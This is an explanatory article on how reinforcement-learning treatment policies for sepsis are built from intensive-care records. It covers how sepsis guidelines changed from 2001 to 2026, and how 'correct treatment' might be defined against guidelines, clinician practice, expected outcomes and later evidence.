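# Defining correct treatment for learned clinical policies when medical guidelines change

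## What are learned treatment policies and clinical guidelines?

A learned treatment policy is a computer program that recommends treatment based on a patient's recorded condition. It learns from records of how earlier patients fared, whereas older decision software follows rules that doctors wrote. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a panel of experts writes from published evidence and revises every few years. Both apply to the same bedside decisions. Much of the research on learned policies concerns sepsis, which requires many treatment decisions in quick succession. An expert panel revised the international sepsis guideline in March 2026.

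### A patient in septic shock

A hypothetical 70-year-old man weighing 70 kg reaches intensive care with pneumonia. He is confused, his skin is mottled and his blood pressure is low. He has sepsis. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) define sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the current international guideline for adults. They report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. The man's circulation is also failing, so he is in septic shock, which carries a higher risk of death.

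His doctors closely watch his mean arterial pressure (MAP) and his lactate. MAP is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). When it falls below about 60, the organs tend to receive less blood. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen or cells stop working properly. A level above 2 mmol/L is part of the definition of septic shock, although lactate is only an indirect sign of blood flow. Suppose his MAP is 54 and his lactate is 4.5.

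His doctors give fluid first. The guideline panel suggests at least 30 mL of crystalloid (a salt solution) per kilogram within three hours, which is 2.1 litres for this man. If his pressure stays low, they start norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels). If the dose keeps climbing, the panel suggests adding a second vasopressor, vasopressin. An hour later, his doctors have new readings and must decide again whether to give another half-litre of fluid, raise or lower the norepinephrine dose, or start vasopressin. Excess fluid given earlier can prolong his time on a ventilator and worsen kidney injury, and in one trial, patients whose doctors used vasopressors to reach a higher MAP had more atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of heart rhythm. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019)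 distinguish treatment from one-time prediction because each treatment decision affects both the patient's future health and the treatments still open to him, which makes its long-term effect harder to estimate.

Clinicians and researchers summarise such a patient's condition with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that dates from 1996. It grades six organ systems (lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, brain and blood clotting) from 0 to 4 each, and a higher total, up to 24, is worse. Part of the score reflects treatment. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* notes that an hour of norepinephrine, even at a low dose, adds 3 of the 4 circulation points, so the man's score can rise when his doctors start the drug, whether or not he has become sicker. A revised version, SOFA-2, appeared in 2025. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) write in *Using the SOFA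 2.0 score* that it keeps the six systems and the grades but moves several thresholds and counts more vasopressors, including vasopressin. They warn that the new variables may not fit established datasets and advise researchers to compute both versions for a time.

### Treatment as a decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. The definitions below follow *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020).

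The state s is the patient's condition at one moment, including mean arterial pressure, lactate, age, weight and anything else in the record. The action a is the treatment given over the next interval. The transition T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state and action. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, compare it to a prognosis. The reward r is a number the algorithm receives at each step, for example +100 at the end if the patient survives and 0 at every other step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and may be a plain table or a neural network. Liu and colleagues liken a policy to a clinical protocol that can take in more detail about the individual.

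Following a policy until discharge or death produces a trajectory, a chain of states, actions and rewards. The discounted sum of its rewards is the return, and the aim of learning is the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The expectation E averages over all the trajectories the policy might produce. A trajectory's probability is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by the policy's probability of the action, π(a | s), and the transition probability, T(s′ | s, a). A designer controls only the π terms. The others depend on which patients arrive and how their bodies respond.

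Choosing the discount factor, γ, involves a medical judgement about how much later outcomes should count. *Offline Deep Q∗ Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses γ = 0.7 in a sepsis experiment, citing the importance of early intervention, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than 3% of its full value. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, train with γ = 0.99, and the same reward keeps about 90%. The discount also depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 for survival at the end of an 80-hour record is worth about 83 at the start if each step lasts four hours, and about 45 if each lasts one.

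Many algorithms find a good policy through a value function, Q(s, a): the return to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The best attainable values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

In words, the value of raising the norepinephrine now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The algorithm starts with rough guesses of these values, adjusts them to bring the two sides of the equation closer together across the data, and then recommends the action with the highest Q in each state.

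People define good treatment for a learned policy by writing the reward function, listing the permitted actions and sometimes adding explicit rules. Together, these choices make up the policy's specification. As Levine and colleagues put it, the reward function defines what to do, and the algorithm finds a way to do it. Gottesman and colleagues hold that the reward needs clinicians' input. They add that even a short-term goal is hard to define in sepsis, because the ideal resuscitation targets remain uncertain.

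### From hospital record to training data

In reinforcement learning, a program usually learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result and adjusts. Levine and colleagues count healthcare among the fields where this is both expensive and dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains a new policy on a fixed set of stored records, and the policy is not used on patients until training is over. The policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy. In a hospital, this is the clinicians' own way of choosing treatment.

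Hospital records contain measurements and treatments taken at irregular times, so researchers must convert them into a sequence of states and actions. Sun and Tang do this with MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012. For each adult with sepsis, they keep up to 28 hours of data before onset and up to 52 hours after it, and divide this period into windows of equal length. Each window has 38 features, of which 33 change over time and 5 stay fixed. A single window shows only part of a patient's condition, so a recurrent neural network, which processes data in sequence, compresses the whole history up to that point into the state. The action is the treatment clinicians gave in the following window, which ensures that the state comes before the treatment. The reward is +100 for survival and 0 otherwise.

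Sun and Tang define coarse actions. They sort the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each time window into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions. With four-hour windows, the 2.1 litres that the man with pneumonia received would fall in the top fluid level (2,000 mL or more), and norepinephrine at 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute would fall in the middle vasopressor level. The actions don't record whether the fluid or the drug came first. All vasopressors also share one dose scale, so a policy trained on this scheme cannot specifically recommend starting vasopressin as a second drug.

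Four-hour windows became the convention after *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used them for the best-known sepsis policy. Eleven of the thirteen studies that Sun and Tang list use them. When Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, the one- and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable estimated results overall, though the ranking changed with the training method. Studies that use the same database also differ in other choices. *Offline Deep Q∗ Estimation with Diffusion Models* uses 41 clinical variables and nine actions. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses 44 features and 25 actions, with a reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death. Two policies "for sepsis on MIMIC-III" may therefore solve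 different problems.

Offline learning can draw only on records of what followed the treatments that clinicians chose. If they rarely gave some dose to patients in a certain state, the algorithm has to extrapolate, and no live trial will correct an estimate that is too optimistic. Sun and Tang address this by estimating how often clinicians chose each action for similar patients and excluding actions whose estimated frequency falls below a threshold. This precaution is sensible, but it also ties the policy to practice in the years the database covers, so the policy cannot choose a treatment that came into use later.

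### How a panel writes a guideline

The 2026 guideline came from a different procedure. Prescott and colleagues describe a committee of 69 people from 23 countries, 38% of whom had practised in a low- or middle-income country. Two professional societies, one American-based and one European, paid for the work, with no industry funding. A separate panel of patients and relatives advised on what patients value.

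Each recommendation begins as a question that specifies the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes. For the hypothetical man's second vasopressor, the question is whether adults in septic shock on rising doses of norepinephrine do better with added vasopressin than with more norepinephrine alone. The panel pooled nine randomised trials with 1,439 patients and found a risk ratio for death of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.01). This suggests a relative reduction of about 11%, although the interval just includes no effect. Vasopressin probably also reduced atrial fibrillation and possibly increased the number of patients who lost blood supply to their fingers or toes.

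The panel then graded its certainty in the evidence using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development, and Evaluations), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Certainty was moderate for vasopressin's effect on mortality. The members considered this certainty together with the balance of benefit and harm, patients' values, resources, equity and cost, and made the recommendation to add vasopressin conditional. A conditional recommendation, worded "we suggest", fits most patients in the situation, but the right choice may depend on circumstances, the patient's values or the hospital's resources. A strong recommendation, worded "we recommend", fits nearly every patient in the situation.

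The final step was a vote, in which at least 75% of the eligible panellists had to respond and at least 80% had to agree. A new or updated statement that missed either threshold could be reworded and voted on up to two more times, but a statement carried over from the 2021 edition without a fresh review of the evidence had only one vote.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) lists 129 statements, of which 81 are conditional recommendations and 17 are strong ones. The strength of a recommendation does not always match the certainty of the evidence. The panel strongly recommends giving antimicrobial drugs for septic shock immediately, ideally within an hour, because the risk of death is so high, even though the evidence is of very low certainty. Its recommendation on vasopressin is weaker, although the evidence is better. The strength of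 a recommendation matters when a learned policy is measured against the guideline, because a departure from a conditional recommendation may be right for the patient concerned. Prescott and colleagues themselves call conditional recommendations less suitable for rigid performance metrics.

A guideline, unlike a policy, does not assign an action to every state. For example, the vasopressin recommendation does not specify the norepinephrine dose at which to start vasopressin. The panel surveyed its members on this and published the answers as a description of practice, stating explicitly that they were not guidance. Of the respondents, 85.1% add vasopressin, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Prescott and colleagues also cite an observational study in which a reinforcement-learning model suggested starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of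 0.20, while the clinicians in the data started it at a median of 0.37. A learned policy can be most useful where the panel has approved a treatment and left its timing open, but there the guideline offers little to check the policy against.

### Records, reward and yardstick

Guidelines are also revised over time. Sepsis guidelines were published in 2004, 2008, 2012, 2016, 2021 and 2026, and each treatment decision falls under the edition in force on that date. A learned policy has no single date of this kind. *Offline Deep Q∗ Estimation with Diffusion Models* came out in August 2026, five months after the latest edition, but it uses MIMIC-III patient records from 2001 to 2012. Its reward is the negative of the patient's next SOFA score, a measure of organ failure from 1996. In simulation, the new policy earns an average reward of −5.33, compared with −5.59 for the clinicians in those records.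 This result favours the policy over practice from 2001 to 2012, but does not show how it would compare with a doctor who follows the 2026 guideline.

According to *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, MIMIC-IV, a later database in the same series, covers patients at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2022, so its records are more recent but also end before the current edition of the guideline. Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2019 that if treatment standards shifted, a learned policy might fail only a year later in the same hospital that supplied its data. The records, the reward and the standard used to judge the policy may each reflect medical opinion from a different time, and any of them can cause a policy to disagree with the current guideline.

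## How has the accepted treatment of sepsis changed?

Many sepsis policies learn from MIMIC-III records, which run from 2001 to 2012. In those years, influential trials favoured two demanding treatment regimes, one for restoring circulation in septic shock and one for controlling blood glucose in intensive care. Larger trials later found no benefit from the circulation regime and more deaths with the glucose regime.

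### Early goal-directed therapy

In 2001, Emanuel Rivers and colleagues reported a single-hospital trial in patients with severe sepsis or septic shock that compared standard therapy with six hours of early goal-directed therapy in the emergency department. *Advanced Hemodynamic Management in Patients with Septic Shock* lists the three numerical goals of the early therapy. Staff gave fluid to bring central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart) to 8–12 mm Hg, and vasoactive drugs to keep mean arterial pressure between 65 and 90 mm Hg. If the blood returning to the heart was still less than 70% saturated with oxygen, they transfused red cells or gave inotropes, drugs that strengthen the heartbeat.

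Mortality was 30.5% with the protocol and 46.5% with standard therapy, or about one fewer death for every six patients treated. More than 94% of patients in both groups received adequate antibiotics immediately, so antibiotics don't explain the gap. According to *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, hospitals quickly adopted the protocol as standard care, and the first Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline included it in 2004.

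The evidence behind that guideline was weak. Its panel graded each recommendation from A (supported by at least two large randomised trials) to E (supported by the weakest kinds of study). *Is the Current Management of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Really Evidence Based?* counted more E grades than all other grades combined. Marik (2011), in *Surviving sepsis*, objected that the main parts of the guideline's six-hour treatment bundle were still based on one single-centre study.

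Three large multicentre trials then tested the protocol again, in the United States (ProCESS), mainly Australia and New Zealand (ARISE), and England (ProMISe).

| Trial | Patients | Mortality with the protocol | Mortality with usual care | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, 2001 | 263 | 30.5% | 46.5% | In hospital |
| ProCESS, 2014 | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% | 60 days |
| ARISE, 2014 | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% | 90 days |
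| ProMISe, 2015 | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% | 90 days |

A third group in ProCESS, treated under a simpler protocol, had a mortality of 18.2%. *Early goal-directed resuscitation for patients with severe sepsis and septic shock* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) pooled six trials with 4,336 patients and found no significant difference in mortality.

The later trials don't prove that the 2001 result was wrong, because the comparison group had changed. Patients in these three trials had received an average of about 30 mL/kg of fluid before randomisation, which Prescott and colleagues take as a sign that this volume had become routine. Usual care in 2014 therefore already included part of what Rivers and colleagues had tested. The 2001 result may also have reflected chance or something particular to one hospital, and the later trials can't distinguish between these explanations. They do show that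 adding the full protocol to the usual care of 2014 brought no further benefit.

Where patients are treated also matters. The 2021 edition of the guideline, *Surviving sepsis campaign* (Evans, Rhodes and colleagues), describes a trial in Zambia of an early resuscitation protocol that relied on simple bedside signs. Patients under the protocol received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid in the first six hours, compared with 2.0 litres under standard care, and 48.1% of them died in hospital, compared with 33%.

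Parts of the 2001 protocol have survived, including the initial MAP target of 65 mm Hg for most adults in septic shock. Central venous pressure is no longer a target, and Evans and colleagues call it a poor indicator of fluid status when used alone. A policy built in 2005 to bring that pressure to 8–12 mm Hg would have followed the guideline of its day, but it would now be giving fluid to reach a target that the panel no longer trusts.

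### Tight glucose control

Also in 2001, Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues reported a trial of 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium. In one group, staff used insulin to keep blood glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL, roughly the normal range. In the other, they started insulin only above 215 mg/dL and aimed for 180 to 200. Mortality in intensive care was 4.6% with tight control and 8.0% without it. The 2004 sepsis guideline advised keeping glucose below 150 mg/dL, a looser limit than the trial's.

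NICE-SUGAR, an international trial published in 2009, enrolled 6,104 medical and surgical patients. Staff aimed for a blood glucose level of 81–108 mg/dL in one group and 180 or less in the other. After 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients had died, compared with 24.9% of the others, a difference of about one death for every 38 patients. Severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerously low glucose level, affected 6.8% of the tightly controlled group and 0.5% of the other.

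Doctors in Leuven compared tight glucose control with tolerating high glucose, whereas the NICE-SUGAR investigators compared it with moderate control. The two results are compatible if very high glucose and aggressive attempts to normalise it are both harmful. Differences between the patients may also have contributed to the different results, since the Leuven patients were all in a surgical unit. The Society of Critical Care Medicine lists a strong 2026 recommendation, with moderate certainty, to start insulin at a glucose level of 180 mg/dL (10 mmol/L) or above.

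### The 2016 definition of sepsis

The group of patients diagnosed with sepsis has changed as well as the treatment. *Machine Learning-Based Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Electronic Health Records* summarises the definition published in 2001, under which a patient had sepsis if they had an infection and at least two of the four signs of systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS): an abnormal temperature, a fast heart rate, fast breathing and an abnormal white cell count. Sepsis with organ dysfunction was called "severe sepsis", and severe sepsis with low blood pressure that persisted despite fluid was called septic shock.

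In 2016, a task force replaced this scheme with the Sepsis-3 definition, which dropped the SIRS requirement and the term "severe sepsis" (Machado, Assunção and colleagues, 2016, *Getting a consensus*). A patient now has sepsis if an infection comes with a change of two or more points in the SOFA score. For septic shock, the patient must also need vasopressors and have a lactate level above 2 mmol/L.

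The task force used patient data to develop the new criteria. *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions* describes the main dataset, 1.3 million patient encounters at 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania, of which 148,907 involved suspected infection. SOFA predicted hospital death among intensive-care patients better than SIRS did. The task force also proposed a quick bedside version, qSOFA, for patients outside intensive care. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign accepted the new definitions in its early 2017 edition, according to *Sepsis Definitions*, but did not adopt qSOFA. Evans and colleagues later recommended against using qSOFA as the only screening tool because it misses too many cases.

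These changes affect which patients count as having sepsis or septic shock. Someone with pneumonia, a fever and a fast pulse but no organ dysfunction had sepsis under the old definition but doesn't under the new one. Someone on norepinephrine with a lactate of 1.8 could count as having septic shock before 2016 but doesn't meet the current criteria. The hypothetical 70-year-old, who has a lactate of 4.5 and needs norepinephrine, is in septic shock under both definitions.

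Researchers can write the 2016 criteria as code and run it over an entire database, as *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb* does for one set of intensive-care records. When the records date from 2001 to 2012, such code selects patients whose doctors used a different definition. Prescott and colleagues intend their guideline for patients whom clinicians diagnose according to local practice, and they accepted evidence from studies that used the older definitions. A cohort selected strictly by the 2016 criteria therefore only approximates the guideline's intended patients. Researchers who adopt SOFA-2 may change again which patients are selected.

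### The 2021 and 2026 editions

Accepted treatment changed less between the 2021 and 2026 editions than the number of new statements suggests. Of the 129 statements in the 2026 edition, 46 address questions that the 2021 edition did not cover. Many of these concern care in the ambulance, discharge from hospital or recovery at home, which are outside the decisions that sepsis policies make. Prescott, Mohr and colleagues (2026) report in *Executive Summary* that the panel carried over 44 of the other 83 statements without a fresh review of the evidence and revisited 39. Only three of the revisited statements differ from the earlier guidance.

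The first changed statement concerns antifungal drugs. In 2021 the panel suggested them for patients at high risk of fungal infection and suggested against them for patients at low risk. In 2026 it merged these into one suggestion against routine use, adding that doctors should consider the drugs case by case in patients with risk factors. No new data prompted the change. The second statement concerns blood pressure monitoring. The 2021 panel suggested measuring pressure through a catheter in an artery, and the 2026 panel accepts either a catheter or a cuff. The third concerns albumin, a blood protein given as a fluid. The 2021 panel suggested it for patients who had already received large volumes of crystalloid. The 2026 panel suggests crystalloid alone, after pooling six trials with 4,383 patients and finding a risk ratio for death of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.14).

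Blood pressure targets, which are not among the three, matter more to a policy that adjusts vasopressors. Both editions strongly recommend an initial mean arterial pressure (MAP) target of 65 mm Hg over higher targets. The 2026 panel added that a range, such as within 5 mm Hg of the target, is reasonable because nobody can hold MAP at exactly 65 mm Hg. It also added a conditional recommendation of 60 to 65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 or over.

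The main trial behind that recommendation was already available in 2021. It compared a target of 60–65 with usual care in 2,463 older patients, and 90-day mortality was 41.0% with the target and 43.8% with usual care. Evans and colleagues interpreted this as a lack of harm and kept a single target for all adults. The 2026 panel pooled results from patients aged 65 or over and found lower mortality with lower targets (risk ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.98).

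Suppose the 70-year-old man is on norepinephrine and his MAP is 68. In a 50-year-old, that reading is within 5 mm Hg of the target, and doctors would have no reason to change the dose. For him it is above the suggested range, so his doctors could reduce the norepinephrine. The limit shouldn't be applied too exactly, though, because patients in the trial's lower-target group had an average MAP of 66.7, slightly above the range their doctors were aiming for.

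The recommendation to use norepinephrine as the first vasopressor has become weaker relative to some alternatives. Evans and colleagues strongly recommended it over all other vasopressors, although their explanatory text calls the preference over selepressin and angiotensin II weak. The 2026 panel keeps the strong recommendation over dopamine, epinephrine and selepressin, but makes the preference over vasopressin and angiotensin II conditional. In two trials with 658 patients, mortality was similar whether doctors started with vasopressin or norepinephrine (risk ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.28), and fewer patients needed dialysis or similar kidney support with vasopressin. Cost and availability strongly favoured norepinephrine. It remains the usual first drug, but starting with vasopressin now departs from a conditional recommendation rather than a strong one.

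In 2021 the panel already suggested adding vasopressin as a second drug when MAP was inadequate on norepinephrine, "instead of escalating the dose of norepinephrine". In 2026 it suggests adding vasopressin for patients "on escalating doses of norepinephrine". Prescott and colleagues regard the two as consistent, and a doctor would probably read them that way too. But a programmer who turned each sentence literally into a rule would get different triggers. If a patient's MAP is on target only because the norepinephrine dose has been rising for hours, the 2026 rule would call for vasopressin and the 2021 rule would not.

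### Trials that came too late for the 2026 edition

The 2026 panel focused on evidence published through June 2025, and the guideline appeared the following March. Prescott and colleagues report that the results of three trials came out after they had settled their recommendations.

SuDDICU tested selective decontamination of the digestive tract, in which staff give antimicrobial drugs to the mouth and gut of ventilated patients to prevent new infections. The panel suggests the treatment for units with little antimicrobial resistance, based on a meta-analysis that found a risk ratio for death of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.99). In the new results, 90-day mortality was 27.9% with decontamination and 29.5% without it, which the panel describes as similar. The ratio of these rates is about 0.95, which is within the earlier interval but gives less support for a survival benefit. Bloodstream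 infections were less common with the treatment (4.9% against 6.9%), as were cultures of resistant organisms (16.8% against 26.8%). The finding on resistant organisms is relevant to a long-running dispute over whether the treatment selects for them. Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026), who are members of the panel, call the recommendation controversial for this reason in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*.

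The EVERDAC trial tested whether patients with circulatory failure could be managed without an arterial catheter unless they met set safety criteria. Among 1,010 patients, 28-day mortality was 34.3% with the non-invasive strategy and 36.9% with the catheter, which met the trial's criterion for noninferiority. The result supports a recommendation that the panel had based on very low-certainty evidence. Using fewer catheters could also change the blood pressure data a learned policy receives. In the studies the panel reviewed, cuff readings of mean arterial pressure (MAP) were within 10 mm Hg of catheter readings only 73% of the time, while the suggested MAP range for older patients is 5 mm Hg wide.

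ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 tested a personalised resuscitation protocol guided by capillary refill time, the time skin takes to regain its colour after being pressed. The trial compared patients first on death, then on time on life support, then on length of hospital stay. Across 1,467 patients, the win ratio was 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.33), meaning that the protocol group had the better outcome in about 116 comparisons for every 100 in which usual care did. Because the measure combines three outcomes, the result doesn't establish that the protocol saves lives. The 2026 panel suggests capillary refill time only as a supplement to other measures, with low certainty, and a future panel might give it more weight.

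Each of the three trials changes how well the evidence supports a 2026 recommendation, but none reverses one. Prescott and colleagues list one ongoing trial on the choice of first vasopressor and two on starting vasopressin.

### What a change alters in a policy

For someone maintaining a learned policy, the useful question about any revision is which part of the policy it affects.

| What changes | Example | Earlier position | Later position | Effect on correct action |
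|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | MAP in septic shock | 65 for all adults (2021) | 60–65 from age 65 (2026) | Changes for older patients with a MAP just above 65 |
| Order or choice of drugs | Albumin after large volumes of crystalloid | Suggested (2021) | Crystalloid alone suggested, albumin still allowed (2026) | The default changes |
| Patient group | Definition of sepsis | Infection and two SIRS signs | Infection and a SOFA change of two points (2016) | Changes who is eligible, not what an eligible patient should receive |
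| Strength of recommendation | Slow infusion of beta-lactam antibiotics | Conditional (2021) | Strong (2026) | None |
| Available treatments | Angiotensin II | No synthetic product in clinical use | In use, but not preferred as first drug | None for the first drug, but a later option appears |

When a guideline changes only the strength of its advice, the correct action stays the same. The 2021 panel suggested giving beta-lactams by prolonged infusion after a loading dose. By 2026, a meta-analysis of 18 trials with 9,108 participants had found a risk ratio for death of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.97), and the suggestion became a recommendation. A policy that followed the 2021 suggestion still complies, though there is now less justification for ignoring the advice.

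A change in certainty alone has even less effect. Of the eight statements that the executive summary lists as consistent with 2021 but different in strength or certainty, five changed only in certainty. Published lists of changes can obscure this. Guideline Central (2026) marks the suggestion to add epinephrine as a third vasopressor as "downgraded", although its wording is almost identical in both editions and only the certainty fell, from low to very low. Anyone who retrained a policy whenever such a label appeared would often do so for a change that did not require different treatment.

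A label can also obscure a change in wording. Guideline Central marks the suggestion to give intravenous corticosteroids in septic shock as downgraded, and the certainty fell again. But the 2021 version applied only to patients with an ongoing need for vasopressors, and the new version drops that condition. The omission probably affects few patients, since the 2016 criteria for septic shock already include vasopressor use, but a rule copied from the new sentence would cover more people than one copied from the old.

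New treatments pose a different problem, because a policy may have no way to recommend them. In 2021, Evans and colleagues described synthetic angiotensin II as recently available. In the main trial, 69.9% of patients who received it reached the blood pressure goal, compared with 23.4% on placebo, though the evidence for a survival benefit was of very low quality. Records that end in 2012 include no examples of its use in routine care. The same problem can arise when an old treatment gains a new role. The 2026 panel suggests actively removing fluid after the acute phase of septic shock, usually with diuretics, which make the kidneys excrete more water. The 25-action scheme that Sun and Tang use covers only the fluid and vasopressors that doctors give, so a policy trained on it can recommend giving no more fluid but can't recommend removing any.

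## What can "correct treatment" mean for a learned policy?

A policy that can't recommend removing fluid is flawed only if removing fluid is sometimes the correct treatment. "Correct" can mean that a treatment follows the guideline in force, that experienced clinicians would choose it, that it offers the best expected outcome under stated values, or that later evidence supports it. These standards often agree, but where they differ, someone has to choose one before calling a policy right or wrong.

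### The guideline in force

A guideline is public and dated, so anyone can check a decision against the edition that applied at the time. This check works best for strong recommendations based on good evidence, such as the 2026 recommendation against starch solutions for resuscitation. Prescott and colleagues expect a substantial proportion of patients not to want a conditionally recommended treatment, so a policy that applied every conditional recommendation to everyone would mistreat some patients even though it matched the guideline's wording.

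*Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) describes a case in which guidelines led to worse advice. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that was making her ankles swell. She was also taking furosemide, a diuretic, for the swelling, and it was worsening her low potassium. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she recovered. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians that cites guidelines and similar documents, proposed more furosemide and two additional drugs. Its advice on heart failure matched the guidelines, but guidelines rarely cover side effects mistaken for a new disease. One patient's recovery is weak evidence for the doctor's plan. A better argument is that the plan removed a known cause of the swelling, which was a good reason to choose it before the outcome was known.

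Guidelines also don't cover every treatment decision. *Policy Learning With Observational Data* (Langevin, 2026) studies hepatitis C treatment for people who also have HIV. Canada has no clear guideline on which drugs to give them, and most of these patients were ineligible for trials of the newer drugs.

### Experienced clinicians

Clinicians can fill these gaps, and they notice things at the bedside that no database records. Kaul and Khurshid accept people as the final judges of empathy, social norms and ethics. They add that a group's majority view usually has a lower average error than the average individual clinician.

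A policy can learn to agree with clinicians by imitating them. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, writes the imitation problem as

π̂ = arg min over π of KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the behaviour policy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The solution π̂ is the policy whose choices are closest to the clinicians' choices. The formula has no term for patient outcomes, so if the clinicians share a mistake, the policy that best matches them repeats it. For example, doctors who followed the 2004 sepsis guideline would have approved of a policy that copied their central venous pressure target. Weisenthal still sees some value in imitation, because departing from standard practice can also cause problems.

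High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. HealthBench, a test of language models' answers to health questions, reported that its grader, the model GPT-4.1, agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. Kaul and Khurshid re-examined 5,105 cases in which the model and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was factually accurate. All three agreed in 66.2% of cases. Even if these unanimous judgements were all correct, the agreement data don't show whether the model or the clinicians were more accurate. If the model was wrong in all the other cases, it was 66.2% accurate and the clinicians were about 88% accurate. If it was right in all of them, it was 100% accurate and the clinicians were 78.5% accurate.

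It also matters whether "agreement" refers to what clinicians write or what they do. In HealthBench Professional, a later test, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the clinicians' criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies of actual care usually find that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Some of that gap comes from outdated knowledge, and some may come from sensible tailoring to the patient. Experts' own practices also differ. On the 2026 sepsis panel, 62.7% of members use an arterial catheter to monitor blood pressure in septic shock, and the rest routinely treat patients without one.

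### The best expected outcome

Weisenthal defines the aim of treatment without reference to what other doctors do:

π* = arg max over π of E_π[ U(T, X) ]

X is the patient's characteristics, T is the treatment, and U, the utility, is how good the result is for that patient. The expectation is the average utility that would result if doctors gave the treatments π chooses, as in a randomised trial. This can differ from the average among patients who received those treatments in practice, because those patients may already have been sicker or healthier.

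Under this standard, two patients with the same test results may need different treatment. Weisenthal gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. One patient may accept the risk of muscle problems to lower their risk of a heart attack, and another may not. A guideline that recommends statins above a fixed level of cardiovascular risk, such as 10%, can't reflect that difference.

The standard can also apply where no guideline exists. Langevin used records from a Canadian cohort to identify a group of patients with about an 80% chance of clearing hepatitis C without treatment. Langevin also estimated that distributing the drugs differently among treated patients could have saved 2.5 to 4.5 million Canadian dollars while improving their health overall.

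Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI should aim at real treatment outcomes but mostly neglects them. They examined 4,609 published clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 nominally concerned treatment. In 702 of those (88.9%), the researchers took guidelines or human opinion as the right answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable tests of treatment based on what happened to real patients. Kaul and Khurshid want AI to help write guidelines, not just read them.

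Their criticism is aimed at general-purpose medical models. It mostly does not apply to sepsis policies, which already learn from patients' outcomes, but these policies have a problem that Weisenthal had described a year earlier. An estimate from records is reliable only if the analyst adjusts for everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If the records omit one of these factors, such as patients' socioeconomic status, the estimate will be wrong and the analyst cannot detect the error from the data. Clinicians who follow guidelines also vary their treatment little, which leaves few comparisons to learn from.

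Langevin says the usual assumption of no hidden confounding is often unrealistic, and instead assumes only that hidden confounders are constant within groups of similar patients. Langevin warns that slight violations of this assumption can still cause important biases. Kaul and Khurshid propose training mainly on records and testing against randomised trials. This would catch some errors, but they concede that trials measure average effects and may enrol an unrepresentative group of patients.

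Better data would not settle which outcomes to value. Langevin notes that many patients with atrial fibrillation and a high risk of stroke go without the anticoagulant warfarin because possible bleeding is given too much weight. According to Azevedo and colleagues, critics faulted earlier sepsis guidelines for putting short-term mortality ahead of long-term outcomes and quality of life. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes disagreement over how AI systems should behave as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but a policy's designers can at least state whose values they used.

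### Later evidence and hindsight

Later evidence can reveal an error that a guideline and most clinicians share. But whether the evidence supports a treatment can change over time. In 2002 the latest trial supported early goal-directed therapy, but by 2015 three larger trials had found no benefit.

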